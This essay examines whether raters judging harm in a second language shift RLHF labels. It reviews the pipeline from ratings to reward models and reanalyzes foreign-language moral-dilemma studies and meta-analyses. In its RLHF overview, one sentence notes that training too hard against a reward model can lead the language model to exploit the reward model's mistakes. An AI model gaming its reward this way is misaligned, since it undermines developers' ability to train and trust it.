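# The foreign-language effect and AI raters who judge harm in a second language

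## What raters do, and the argument from foreign-language research

The foreign-language effect is a change in a person's judgment or choice caused by doing a task in a foreign language instead of their native one. Since 2012 psychologists have reported it in decisions about risk, moral dilemmas and judgments of wrongdoing. It may matter for AI because companies pay people to judge text, including whether a reply is harmful or offensive, and use those judgments to train and test their models. Much of that text is in English, and many raters grew up speaking another language. If reading in a foreign language changes how harmful the text seems to them, it may also change what the models learn about harm.

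### From a rating to a model's behaviour

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This teaches it to continue documents, both good and bad, so developers have to train it further before it behaves like an assistant. They usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards responses that people prefer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process.

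The people who give the feedback are called raters or annotators. One might be a woman in Manila who grew up speaking Tagalog, learned English at school and does this work in English. Her screen shows a message from a user who wants his neighbour to turn the music down, with two replies from a model. Reply A drafts an anonymous note that ends "you will regret it if this goes on". Reply B drafts a polite complaint. She clicks the better one. In another task she sees only reply A and rates it on a scale from completely safe to completely harmful. Her answer depends partly on whether the note's last line strikes her as a threat or as grumbling.

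Several steps lie between her click and the behaviour of a model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets them out in their simplest form:

1. Raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. If several people ranked the same output, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority rule.
3. The combined rankings train a reward model, a second model that can give any response a score.
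4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Qualities such as politeness or harmlessness also seldom have one correct answer that a model could copy. Their running example is a real pair of replies to a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the rater preferred that reply. The data record only which reply won, so the reward model has to learn from many other pairs whether the rater cared about the correct name or liked the caution.

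The reward model is often itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by a part that outputs a single number. Once trained, it scores responses that no person has read, so a pattern in the raters' choices, intended or not, can spread to prompts that none of them saw. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, because training it too hard to raise its score may lead it to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They usually repeat the process, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems in which preference data, safety policies and reward models all change repeatedly. Some methods drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons.

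Harm labels can also affect users more directly. A developer can use them to train a classifier that sorts text into safe and unsafe, and put it in front of the main model as a filter. The chip company NVIDIA has built one that checks the user's prompt, any image and the assistant's reply, then returns a verdict and a list of the categories that the content violates. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that in-house annotators labelled images for it, and that the team translated this English data into 12 languages. A judgment made in English can therefore train the filter to assess content in Hindi or Spanish. Singh and colleagues warn that such labels can reflect the annotators' cultural backgrounds, their reading of the policy, and fatigue, but they don't list the language in which an annotator works.

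Labeling the same material twice makes it easier to see how much a classifier depends on its labels. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, annotators relabeled prompts from an existing dataset and switched 27.5% of them between safe and harmful. These were borderline cases drawn from the errors of a strong classifier, so the figure would presumably be lower for ordinary text. Training on the new labels raised the average F1 score, which combines how much harmful text a classifier catches with how often the text it flags is harmful, from 0.800 to 0.811. Because the score changed so little, a benchmark of this kind might not reveal a smaller, more systematic change in the labels.

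The human part of this work is large, at least at one company. In the system card published with its 2026 model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Roughly 50,000 people had access to its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). These are exchanges with a model, not ratings, so they give only a sense of scale.

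AI systems now do some of the judging. In Constitutional AI, a model compares two responses under a written list of principles, and its preferences replace the human labels for harmlessness. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites work in which feedback from a model did about as well as human feedback on summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue. Where a developer relies on this method, a shift in human judgment can affect the labels only indirectly, for example through earlier ratings that shaped the judging model. Faults in human ratings could therefore still matter, but less than if people supplied the labels directly.

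### Native language, foreign language and two dilemmas

Researchers use L1 for a person's native language and L2 for a foreign or second language learned later, often at school. For the rater in Manila, Tagalog is L1 and English is L2.

The experiments mostly concern a narrower group than everyone who works in a second language. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, define a foreign language as one learned in a classroom, outside the places where its native speakers commonly use it. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, likewise recruited late learners who had not grown up with the language at home, and in one experiment they excluded Spanish speakers who had spent more than ten months in an English-speaking country. This description fits English in Manila or Nairobi badly, because English is an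 official language of both the Philippines and Kenya, and a rater there may have read, argued and worked in it for twenty years.

Much of the research on moral judgment uses two imaginary cases about a runaway trolley, which come from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. Experimenters often cite Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) as the source. Joshua Greene gives short versions of both cases in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"*.

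In the **switch dilemma**, a trolley will kill five people if it stays on its course. You can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person instead. Is it permissible to divert it?

In the **footbridge dilemma**, the trolley is again heading for five people. You are standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a large man. The only way to save the five is to push him off the bridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him. Is it permissible to push him?

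The numbers are the same in both dilemmas, yet most people accept turning the trolley and refuse to push the man. Accepting the harmful act that produces the better total outcome is called a utilitarian choice. Refusing it, in line with a moral rule such as the one against killing, is called a deontological choice. Geipel and colleagues, who write "consequentialist" where others write "utilitarian", follow Greene in using these terms to describe the answer and leave the motive open. Someone who would push the man after thinking carefully about saving lives gives the same "utilitarian" answer as someone who feels little aversion to pushing him. This matters for foreign-language research because Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people give more utilitarian answers to the footbridge dilemma in a foreign language, which could come from more reasoning or from less feeling.

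### The argument in six premises

The step from these experiments to AI raters is longer than it first looks. Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. People judge differently in L2 than in L1.
2. The difference is a shift in judgment, and not only misunderstanding or random answering.
3. The shift carries over from dilemmas to ratings of harm and offence.
4. Raters make a substantial share of ratings in L2, under conditions where the effect operates.
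5. The shift survives aggregation and training.
6. The result is a worse account of human values.

The first five premises are empirical, so experiments, surveys of the workforce and tests on trained models could confirm or refute them. Premise 6 is normative. It depends on which judgment a system should learn from when the same person gives two different ones, and data on how people rate can't settle that alone.

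To establish premise 1, researchers randomly assign people with the same native language to read the same material in L1 or L2. This separates the effect of the task's language from the effects of nationality and upbringing, which a comparison of Filipino and American raters would not do.

Random answering, the rival explanation in premise 2, can look just like a moral shift. Suppose 20% of people would push the man when they read the footbridge dilemma in L1, and that in L2 one reader in five gets lost and picks one of the two answers at random. The share who push rises to 26% (four fifths of 20%, plus a fifth of 50%), though no one's morals have changed. Costa and colleagues included the switch dilemma to help tell the two explanations apart. If 80% accept turning the trolley in L1, the same rate of guessing lowers that share to 74%. Guessing moves both shares towards 50%, so it should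 make people look more utilitarian on the footbridge and less so at the switch.

In premise 3, the argument moves from trolley dilemmas to the rater's task. The rater in Manila reads a sentence that somebody might send to a neighbour and decides how bad it is, often under written guidelines. She is not weighing one life against five, and a tendency towards utilitarian choices does not predict whether she will find the sentence more or less harmful. Her task is closer to judging ordinary wrongdoing, such as jumping a queue or telling a lie. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review chapter, covers such judgments alongside the dilemmas.

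Premise 4 depends on how many raters work in a second language and under what conditions. Counting the raters whose L1 isn't English is not enough if the effect occurs in classroom learners and fades in people who live with the language. The kind of task also matters because, according to the review chapter, the effect occurs mainly where both emotion and language are central. A rater who compares two pieces of code in L2 therefore probably doesn't count toward the relevant share.

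What happens to the ratings afterwards, the subject of premise 5, depends on whether raters err in all directions or lean the same way. Take a reply that 60% of people would call harmful in L1, and let a large panel decide by majority. If one rater in five guesses, the share falls to 58% and the label is still "harmful". Now suppose instead that working in L2 lowers the share to 45%. A panel that works wholly in L2 labels the reply harmless, and hiring more such raters only makes that result more certain. With a mixed panel the outcome turns on the mix: if half the raters work in L2 the pooled share is 52.5% and the label stands, while at four fifths it drops to 48% and the label flips. (All these figures are invented.)

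Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same point about stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They argue that if distressing work shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction, the shift may not cancel out when developers pool the labels, and the reward model may learn it. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not claim to have found it in any deployed model. Their reasoning also casts doubt on the common practice of checking label quality by measuring how well raters agree, because raters who have all shifted together will still agree well. Coyne describes another check, which compares raters' labels with reference labels that the designers wrote. This could expose the shift, provided the designers judged the items in their own L1.

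That leaves premise 6. Coyne mainly argues that developers rarely say what raters' judgments are for, and that what counts as a fault in those judgments depends on their purpose. A developer may want raters only to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. The Manila rater's label is then wrong whenever it differs from the one the designers would have given, whichever language she used. If her label is instead meant as evidence of whether the note to the neighbour is harmful, the question is whether she judges this more accurately in Tagalog or in English. Coyne's third possibility is that raters have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. In that case, someone has to decide which of her two judgments to count as her view.

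According to the review chapter, a foreign language can improve decisions that emotion would otherwise bias, and can worsen those that depend on emotional and social sensitivity. Costa and colleagues hold that a moral decision should not depend on whether the language is native. If they are right, a person who answers differently in two languages has made a mistake in at least one of them, but it could be in L1 rather than L2.

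## The first experiments on moral dilemmas

The claim that people judge moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language goes back to two experiments that Costa and colleagues published in 2014. They expected a foreign language to weaken the emotional aversion to pushing a man to his death, so they predicted more utilitarian choices, which is what they found. They also had some reason to expect the opposite, because stress and mental load had made people less utilitarian in earlier studies, and reading in a foreign language brings a little of both.

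### Four groups on the footbridge

In the first experiment, 317 people read the footbridge dilemma, with a cartoon of the scene, and decided whether to push the man. On average they were 21, had started learning their L2 at 14 and rated their reading of it at 3.1 out of 5. The researchers randomly assigned people within each of four language groups to L1 or L2. Participants used the assigned language for everything, including the consent form and the conversation with the experimenter.

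| Native language | Foreign language | People | Would push, in L1 | Would push, in L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| English | French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| Korean | English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| Spanish or English | Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |

Over all four groups, 20% chose to push in L1 and 33% in L2. (The rows of the table actually pool to about 17% in L1, unless the random split was very uneven. Using that figure would widen the gap, so the discrepancy doesn't count against the claim.)

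The Hebrew group stands out, but it had only 18 members, and its percentages are consistent with one of ten people in one language and six of eight in the other. Costa and colleagues attributed the huge gap to the small sample and repeated the analysis without that group. The shares became 21% and 31%, a difference that is barely statistically significant. By a rough calculation, its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 20 percentage points. The difference was in the predicted direction in all four groups, which is encouraging, but this experiment alone can't show whether the effect is large or tiny.

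### Foreignness or culture

The first experiment left another explanation open. Spanish was the foreign language in its largest group, and Spanish-speaking societies tend to be more collectivist than English-speaking ones. Reading Spanish might have brought to mind norms that put the common good first, and those people might have pushed more often for that reason, whether or not Spanish was foreign to them.

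For the second experiment the researchers therefore recruited 397 native speakers of Spanish who had learned English and 328 native speakers of English who had learned Spanish. Each of these 725 students answered both the footbridge and the switch dilemma, in a single language. On the footbridge, 18% chose to push in L1 and 44% in L2. Split by native language, the results were:

| | Would push, reading Spanish | Would push, reading English |
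| --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers of Spanish | 19% | 47% |
| Native speakers of English | 40% | 18% |

Each group was readier to push in its foreign language. If Spanish itself made people readier to push, both groups would have chosen to push more often in Spanish. Averaged over the two groups, about 30% chose to push in Spanish and 33% in English, so which language the students read made hardly any difference. A flawed translation would not explain this pattern either. If the English version made the push sound milder, it would have done so for native speakers reading it too, but they chose to push least of all.

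Testing Spanish speakers in English and English speakers in Spanish controls for effects specific to either language, but not for effects that come with reading a foreign language in general, such as difficulty following the text.

### How much guessing would it take?

With the real figures it is possible to calculate how much random answering it would take to imitate the shift on the footbridge. Let *g* be the share of L2 answers that are coin flips, and suppose everyone else answers as people do in L1. To get from 18% to 44% on the footbridge,

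0.18 × (1 − *g*) + 0.50 × *g* = 0.44,

which gives *g* = 0.26 / 0.32, or about 81%. Four in five students would have had to answer at random. The switch dilemma, where 81% chose to divert the trolley in L1 (the two 81s are a coincidence), would then have come out at

0.81 × 0.19 + 0.50 × 0.81 ≈ 0.56.

The actual figure in L2 was 80%.

That result doesn't rule out a smaller amount of guessing. If a quarter of the L2 students guessed, while the share of the others willing to divert the trolley rose from 81% to 90%, the two changes would cancel out and leave the total at 80%. But for the footbridge total to reach 44%, about 42% of the students who weren't guessing would have to have chosen to push. That is 24 points above the L1 figure, so even in this case nearly all of the shift would be real.

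Students who didn't understand a dilemma may have tended to say yes rather than answer at random. If about 42% of the L2 students didn't understand and four in five of those said yes, the footbridge figure would rise from 18% to 44% and the switch figure would stay at 81%. That matches the data almost perfectly, so the switch dilemma doesn't rule this explanation out. The better argument against it is that the L2 students rated their understanding of the text at about 85% on average, which is hard to reconcile with so many of them not understanding it.

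For a more direct check, researchers in a later experiment replaced the usual question, "Would you push the man?", with "Would you let five people die?", so that a habit of saying yes would produce fewer utilitarian answers. People still gave more utilitarian answers in L2, according to *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, a review of 57 experiments by Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024). A similar rewording in a more proficient sample produced no significant effect, so the check is good but not conclusive.

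Costa and colleagues drew a second conclusion from the switch dilemma, that a foreign language makes no difference when the act is less emotionally aversive. This conclusion is weaker than the first because 81% already chose to divert the trolley in L1, leaving little room for an increase. Costa and colleagues concede that they may have hit a ceiling. In a 2015 study of native Italian speakers by Geipel and colleagues, only 54% chose to divert the trolley in L1, compared with 68% in L2. The difference wasn't significant, but with 104 people the study could easily have missed a real effect. The shift could therefore still extend to milder dilemmas.

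### Comprehension and proficiency

Both experiments excluded people who had trouble with the language. In the first, Costa and colleagues dropped 41 participants for failing to understand the scenario and another 31 for other reasons, such as having grown up with the language that was meant to be foreign to them. Only the foreign-language packet had a comprehension check, so presumably most or all of the 41 came from the L2 condition, which would have lost about a fifth of its participants. That leaves a comparison between everyone who read the dilemma in L1 and the better readers among those who got it in L2.

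About 52 of the 159 people left in the L2 condition chose to push. If the 41 excluded people had stayed and answered as people did in L1, the L2 figure would have been about 30% instead of 33%. If none of them had pushed, it would have been 26%. Most of the effect would disappear only if nearly all of them had declined to push. Keeping them would also have had a drawback, since confused readers are the most likely to guess. In *Are people really less moral in their foreign language*, a study of Russian speakers, Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) found that comprehension does matter for the effect.

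In the second experiment, the researchers excluded any student who rated their own understanding of a problem below 50%. They don't report how many students they excluded.

Students also rated their own proficiency. Costa and colleagues divided the L2 students into those above and those below the average rating. Compared with L1 students, the less proficient were 32 percentage points more likely to push and the more proficient 20 points. Since 18% of L1 students chose to push, roughly 50% of the less proficient and 38% of the more proficient must have done so. Guessing by the whole less proficient half would explain their 50%, but it would also have lowered their rate of choosing to switch to 50%, and the total L2 rate on that dilemma to about 65%.

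The researchers made this split after seeing the data, and the difference between the two groups is only moderately strong (p = .024). Self-ratings are also a rough measure of proficiency, because people differ in how they like to see themselves. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues warn about this and note that 86% of the experiments they reviewed relied on self-ratings alone. Still, across the later experiments, they also found a less consistent effect among highly proficient people. The students in the second experiment had spent an average of one to three months in a country where people speak their L2. A rater in Manila who has worked in English for years is closer to the more proficient half, and may be well beyond it, so 20 points is probably too high a guess for her.

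### Thirty students are not thirty strangers

The weakest point of the second experiment is how Costa and colleagues assigned students to a language. They ran the experiment in classrooms of 10 to 50 students, and everyone in a room used the same language, but they analyzed the answers as if each student had been assigned separately.

Students in one class often resemble each other. They study the same subject, and a psychology class may have heard about the trolley problem from the same lecturer. Thirty answers from such a class therefore contain less information than thirty answers from strangers. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024) warn in *Including variants on randomized trials* that treating such answers as independent, which they call a unit-of-analysis error, makes results look more certain than they are.

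The footbridge result had a chi-square of 57.3. This statistic measures how far a difference exceeds what chance would usually produce, and for a comparison like this one anything above 3.84 counts as significant. An approximate correction is to divide it by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the average class size. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between classes. If it is 0, classmates are no more alike than strangers and the correction changes nothing. Costa and colleagues report neither the average class size nor the ICC, so both have to come from elsewhere. Thirty is the middle of their range of class sizes, and with that value the correction works out as follows:

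| ICC | Design effect | Corrected chi-square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 36.3 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 23.4 |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | 14.7 |
| 0.20 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

Higgins and colleagues describe ICCs below 0.05 as typical. In *Teacher–child relationships and preschool peer acceptance*, a study of 12 preschool classrooms, the ICCs for social and emotional measures ranged from 0.019 to 0.068. When a study gives no figure, the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government program that reviews education research, assumes 0.20 for school achievement and 0.10 for other outcomes. With an ICC of 0.10, the 725 students provide about as much information as 186 independent ones, and the result is still clearly significant. It would fall to the threshold of significance only if differences between classes accounted for nearly half of the variation in whether students would push the man, which seems very unlikely.

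The correction assumes, however, that classes were randomly assigned to a language. Costa and colleagues don't say how they assigned the classes or how many there were. If linguistics students mostly read in the foreign language and architecture students mostly read in their native one, the two conditions would differ in more than language, and adjusting for clustering wouldn't fix that.

One result hints at such a difference. Some of the students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that measure logical reasoning. In L2, 60% solved at least one, against 47% in L1. Costa and colleagues take this as a sign that the L2 students understood what they read. It could also be that the L2 classes had stronger students, or that the exclusions had removed weaker ones. Stronger students probably don't explain the footbridge result, because the increase in L2 was 27 points among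 those who solved none of the problems, about the same as overall. But the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

Because the first experiment assigned individuals at random, its gap of 10 to 13 points is a better guide to the size of the effect than the 26-point gap, which came from the weaker design.

### Later scrutiny

The University of Chicago's repository has only the original version of Costa and colleagues' paper and lists no correction. A companion paper on choices about risk and money, published the same year by an overlapping team, did draw published criticism. The team had tested for a bias in L1 and again in L2, and concluded from the two results that the bias was smaller in L2. Wickelmaier (2015), in *On not testing the foreign-language effect*, pointed out that this conclusion requires testing the difference itself, ran that test on the original data, and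 judged the conclusions invalid for four of the five studies. The team reported in a corrigendum that the effect was significant when they combined all five.

The paper on moral dilemmas has a similar gap. Costa and colleagues analyzed the footbridge and switch dilemmas separately and inferred that language affects one more than the other. The inference holds up in this case. Based on the published percentages, reading in L2 multiplied the odds of pushing the man by about 3.6 and the odds of diverting the trolley by about 0.9. These odds ratios remain significantly different even after a clustering correction with an ICC of 0.10.

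The students had very little to judge, and no reanalysis can make up for that. The second experiment took about ten minutes, the answers had no consequences, and the whole effect comes from a single imaginary act. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues describe a later study that used 22 dilemmas involving direct harm and found no effect of language across the set, though it did find one for the footbridge dilemma. A meta-analysis cited in *Beyond Trolleyology* found a significant effect only for dilemmas involving direct harm, and that effect was very small.

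## How well the moral effect has replicated

By 2022, four teams had pooled the experiments that followed Costa and colleagues' first two. All four found more utilitarian choices in a second language on average, but their estimates are far below the 26-point gap that Costa and colleagues found in classrooms. The teams also disagree about who shows the effect, and several careful experiments published since 2021 haven't found it.

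### Four averages

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, which depends on which studies the researchers include. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021) covered several kinds of decision and analysed the moral ones separately. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, included only experiments in which bilinguals chose between two answers to a moral dilemma. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, used broader criteria that allowed master's theses, answers on a scale and stories about everyday wrongdoing. This gave them 97 effects from 9,672 people in 19 papers.

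The fourth meta-analysis, also from 2022, is the largest, with 91 experiments and 13,886 participants from 15 peer-reviewed articles in English. About a fifth of the experiments concern risk rather than morals, and the team excluded results that weren't decisions, such as ratings of how wrong an act seemed. All four teams drew on much the same literature, so their agreement doesn't amount to four separate confirmations.

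The teams report their averages in two different units. Hedges' *g* is the difference between the two language groups divided by the spread of answers within them, and 0.2 usually counts as small. An odds ratio is the odds of a choice in L2 divided by the odds in L1, so 1 means no difference. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021), in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, give Circi and colleagues' average as 0.22. The last column below translates each figure into the share who would push the man in L2 if 20% would do so in L1. (The conversion from *g* is approximate.)

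| | Average effect | 20% in L1 becomes, in L2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circi and colleagues, moral decisions | *g* = 0.22 | 27% |
| Zhu and colleagues, all moral tasks | *g* = 0.23 | 28% |
| Zhu and colleagues, personal dilemmas | *g* = 0.32 | 31% |
| Zhu and colleagues, impersonal dilemmas | *g* = 0.11 | 23% |
| The 91 experiments, moral and risky choices | odds ratio 1.34 | 25% |

In the last row, 20% in L1 means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.34 gives odds of 0.335, which is a share of 25%, so five more people in every hundred would push the man.

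In a personal dilemma, such as the footbridge, the decision-maker harms the victim directly, while in an impersonal one, such as the switch, the harm is more remote. Zhu and colleagues state in their abstract that impersonal dilemmas show no foreign-language effect, but their detailed results include a small one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.20. It comes mostly from studies that let people answer on a scale, which averaged 0.27, compared with 0.05 for yes-or-no answers. This difference could interest anyone who collects severity scores from raters, but the scale average comes from only eight effects, four of them from the same 256 people. For everyday wrongdoing, which is closer to a rater's work, the average was 0.12, and the true effect could easily be zero.

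### Where a new experiment might land

In the 91-experiment analysis, 72.8% of the variation between results is beyond what chance would produce (this figure is called I²). The true effect therefore seems to differ a lot between experiments, and the average may describe few of them. In 95% of new, similar studies, the true effect should fall between an odds ratio of 0.29 and one of 6.11 (the prediction interval). If 20% of people push the man in L1, that range means 7% to 60% would push him in L2.

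The same interval makes it possible to estimate how often the effect would be absent or reversed. Odds ratios multiply, so the calculation uses their logarithms, on which scale "no effect" is 0:

- The ends of the interval become −1.24 and 1.81, so the centre is at 0.29 and each half is 1.52 wide.
- Half of a 95% interval spans about two standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 0.77.
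- "No effect" lies 0.29 / 0.77, or about 0.37, standard deviations below the centre.

About 35% of a normal distribution falls below that point, so in roughly one new setting out of three, people would be no more utilitarian in L2 than in L1.

The analysis interprets the interval more hopefully, arguing that because most of it lies above 1, the great majority of similar studies should be able to find the effect. But while 88% of the interval from 0.29 to 6.11 lies above 1 on an ordinary scale, only 59% does on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale suits odds ratios better because it treats 0.5 and 2 as equally strong effects in opposite directions, whereas the ordinary scale squeezes all the reversed effects between 0 and 1.

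A study also needs enough participants to detect any effect. By a rough calculation, a new experiment with 150 people, about the average for these studies, would get a significant result in the expected direction about 30% of the time and in the opposite direction about 10% of the time.

The recorded results look somewhat better than that. Of the 97 effects that Zhu and colleagues list, 72 point in the expected direction, 23 point the other way and two are zero. Among personal dilemmas, 39 of 50 point in the expected direction. The 35% figure also covers several tasks, including the switch dilemma and choices about risk, so someone who reran the footbridge dilemma would probably have better odds.

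### Missing studies and repeated people

Published results may overstate the effect, because small studies that find nothing may go unpublished. A funnel plot can help detect this by plotting each study's result against its precision. Small studies are noisy, so if all of them were published, their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. In the plot of the 91 experiments, the least precise studies show the largest effects, and the team notes that less precise studies with no effect or a reversed one are completely missing.

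A formal test for this asymmetry wasn't significant, and the team suspects that the asymmetry comes from real differences between the studies. They may be right, but the test can easily miss a bias when results vary this much. The team also gives no average corrected for missing studies, so it is hard to know how far a correction would lower the 1.34.

Some null results exist outside the journals. *Wait, Did I Do That?*, a thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, describes two experiments with 119 German and 68 Dutch participants who were highly proficient in English. Language made no difference to their initial choices. But the nine effects that Zhu and colleagues took from three Chinese master's theses average 0.23, the same as the average for their whole collection, although two very large effects account for nearly all of that average.

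The meta-analyses may also treat related answers as independent, as Costa and colleagues did with their classrooms. Someone who judges six dilemmas can enter the data six times. Zhu and colleagues' 97 effects come from only 46 independent samples. For both dilemmas in Costa and colleagues' second experiment, they enter the results once for all 725 students and again for each native-language group, so every student counts four times. Removing the duplicates would lower the average for personal dilemmas only from 0.32 to perhaps 0.31, though the confidence intervals may be too narrow. The largest meta-analysis very probably has the same problem, since it draws 91 "experiments" from 15 articles and classifies each by a single dilemma or problem.

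The summaries don't always agree about what an experiment found, either. Experiment 2a in a 2017 paper by Corey, Costa and others included a personal dilemma, and Zhu and colleagues list the result as *g* = −0.04, which is effectively zero. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues count the same experiment among those in which the footbridge dilemma produced the effect. At least one of these entries must be wrong. A single error would barely change an average of 97 effects, but it is a reason not to rely on the average's second decimal place.

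### Preregistered tests

In a preregistered study, the researchers put their hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis plan on record before they collect data. This leaves them less room to find an effect by trying several analyses.

Nadarevic and colleagues preregistered two experiments with native German speakers and expected to find the effect. In the laboratory, 64 people, nearly all psychology students, judged eight dilemmas in four versions each, in German or in English. Only the standard version of each dilemma, in which breaking a moral rule brings the better outcome, is comparable with earlier studies. On the standard versions, people made the utilitarian choice 48% of the time in German and 42% in English, a small difference in the opposite of the expected direction.

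The researchers worried that 32 judgments in a row had made people inattentive. For the second experiment, which they ran online, they cut the number to four and recruited far more people. Of the 505 in the final sample, 124 saw the standard versions, and they made the utilitarian choice 33% of the time in German and 38% in English. That difference wasn't significant. Four dilemmas appeared in both experiments:

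| Utilitarian choice | Laboratory, German | Laboratory, English | Online, German | Online, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push the man off the footbridge | 17% | 4% | 19% | 24% |
| Shoot one hostage so that terrorists free five | 47% | 32% | 39% | 35% |
| Torture a suspected kidnapper to find the children | 56% | 71% | 54% | 72% |
| Give a contagious patient a medicine that will kill her | 28% | 14% | 19% | 22% |

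Only the torture dilemma moved in the expected direction by a similar amount both times, and the difference was barely significant online (p = .049) and not significant in the laboratory. The laboratory figures for the footbridge dilemma represent one person out of 28 in English and six out of 36 in German. Nadarevic and colleagues had followed Costa and colleagues in excluding people who had spent more than ten months in an English-speaking country. When they included those ten people, the reversed footbridge effect became significant, which shows how much a small study's results can depend on one exclusion rule. They conclude that if there is an effect, it "must be quite small and/or very fragile and context specific".

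Their experiments can't rule out a small effect, though. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% on a single dilemma with the usual 80% power takes about 2,200 people, more than any experiment on Zhu and colleagues' list had. The online result, an odds ratio of about 1.26, is close to the average of 1.34 in the largest meta-analysis, but 124 people were too few to distinguish it from no effect.

Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, planned for a larger effect. They took an odds ratio of 1.64 from an earlier meta-analysis, apparently the one by Stankovic and colleagues, and calculated that they needed 125 people. They describe their work as a registered report, meaning that a journal normally accepts the plan before the data exist, so a null result can't prevent publication. In the first of two studies, 150 people in the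 United States who had grown up with only English and reported fluent Spanish judged 24 dilemmas, half of them personal. They took part online through Prolific, which pays people to participate in research, so they resemble paid raters more than psychology students do.

The odds ratio for working in Spanish was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.38. The interval excludes the 1.64 that the researchers had planned for, but it just includes 1.34. For personal dilemmas alone, the odds ratio is about 0.90 if the statistical model used impersonal dilemmas as its baseline, as it seems to have. People still took longer to decide in Spanish, felt less sure and more often changed their minds when they saw the dilemma again. In the second study, 121 people judged 20 other dilemmas. They were again slower in Spanish, but neither their utilitarian nor their deontological tendencies changed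 significantly.

Only 59 of the 150 people in the first study were in the Spanish condition, which is one weakness. Participants also had to pass a comprehension question in their assigned language before they could continue, which may have removed the weaker readers of Spanish. If the effect fades with proficiency, those readers would have been among the most likely to show it.

A rough pooling of Hu and colleagues' first study with the two German ones, allowing for the same person answering several dilemmas, gives an odds ratio of 1.0 with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.3. An effect as large as the average of 1.34 is therefore unlikely, at least among people like these who judge several dilemmas in a row.

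Two other recent studies used languages that are less alike than German and English. Privitera, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Modulatory role of foreign language experience on the Moral Foreign Language Effect*, preregistered an experiment with Mandarin speakers at an English-language university in China. The 106 students in the final sample answered three dilemmas, each in a personal and an impersonal version. Working in English multiplied the odds of the utilitarian choice by about 3.5 when it meant killing one patient for organs that would save others. It cut those odds by more than half in a dilemma about a burning building and made no clear difference in the trolley dilemma. A study that used only one of these dilemmas could therefore have reported a strong replication, a reversal or no clear effect. Yavuz, Küntay and Brouwer (2023), in *The effect of foreign language and psychological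 distance on moral judgment*, found no effect in Turkish speakers of English, either among 203 people given the trolley and footbridge dilemmas or among 467 given more realistic scenarios.

Hu and colleagues suspect publication bias and call for an analysis that includes unpublished results. Nadarevic and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call speculative. The effect may wear off when people judge many dilemmas, because they may respond less emotionally after the first few, whatever language they are reading. Studies that used large sets of dilemmas have mostly failed to find the effect. If it does fade this way, it would be gone early in a rater's shift, because raters judge one item after another.

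### Proficiency, daily use and similar languages

If a foreign language changes judgment because it is hard to read or carries little emotion, the change should shrink as people get better at the language. Stankovic and colleagues found this pattern for personal dilemmas, where people who rated their second-language reading more highly were less likely to make the utilitarian choice. Circi and colleagues found no such relationship, and none appeared in the 91-experiment analysis.

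Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues agree with Stankovic. They sorted 57 experiments from 11 articles by the participants' average self-rating, counting 70% of the scale or above as high proficiency. For personal dilemmas, nearly 85% of the experiments at intermediate proficiency showed a significant effect, but only about half of those at high proficiency did. For the footbridge dilemma alone, the shares were about 90% and 56%. Impersonal dilemmas mostly showed no effect at either level.

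This method has weaknesses. It gives an experiment with 60 people the same weight as one with 700, and it treats a result that just misses significance as a failure. The review also chose the 70% line after looking at how the results fell along the scale, although it cites Stankovic and colleagues' findings to support the split.

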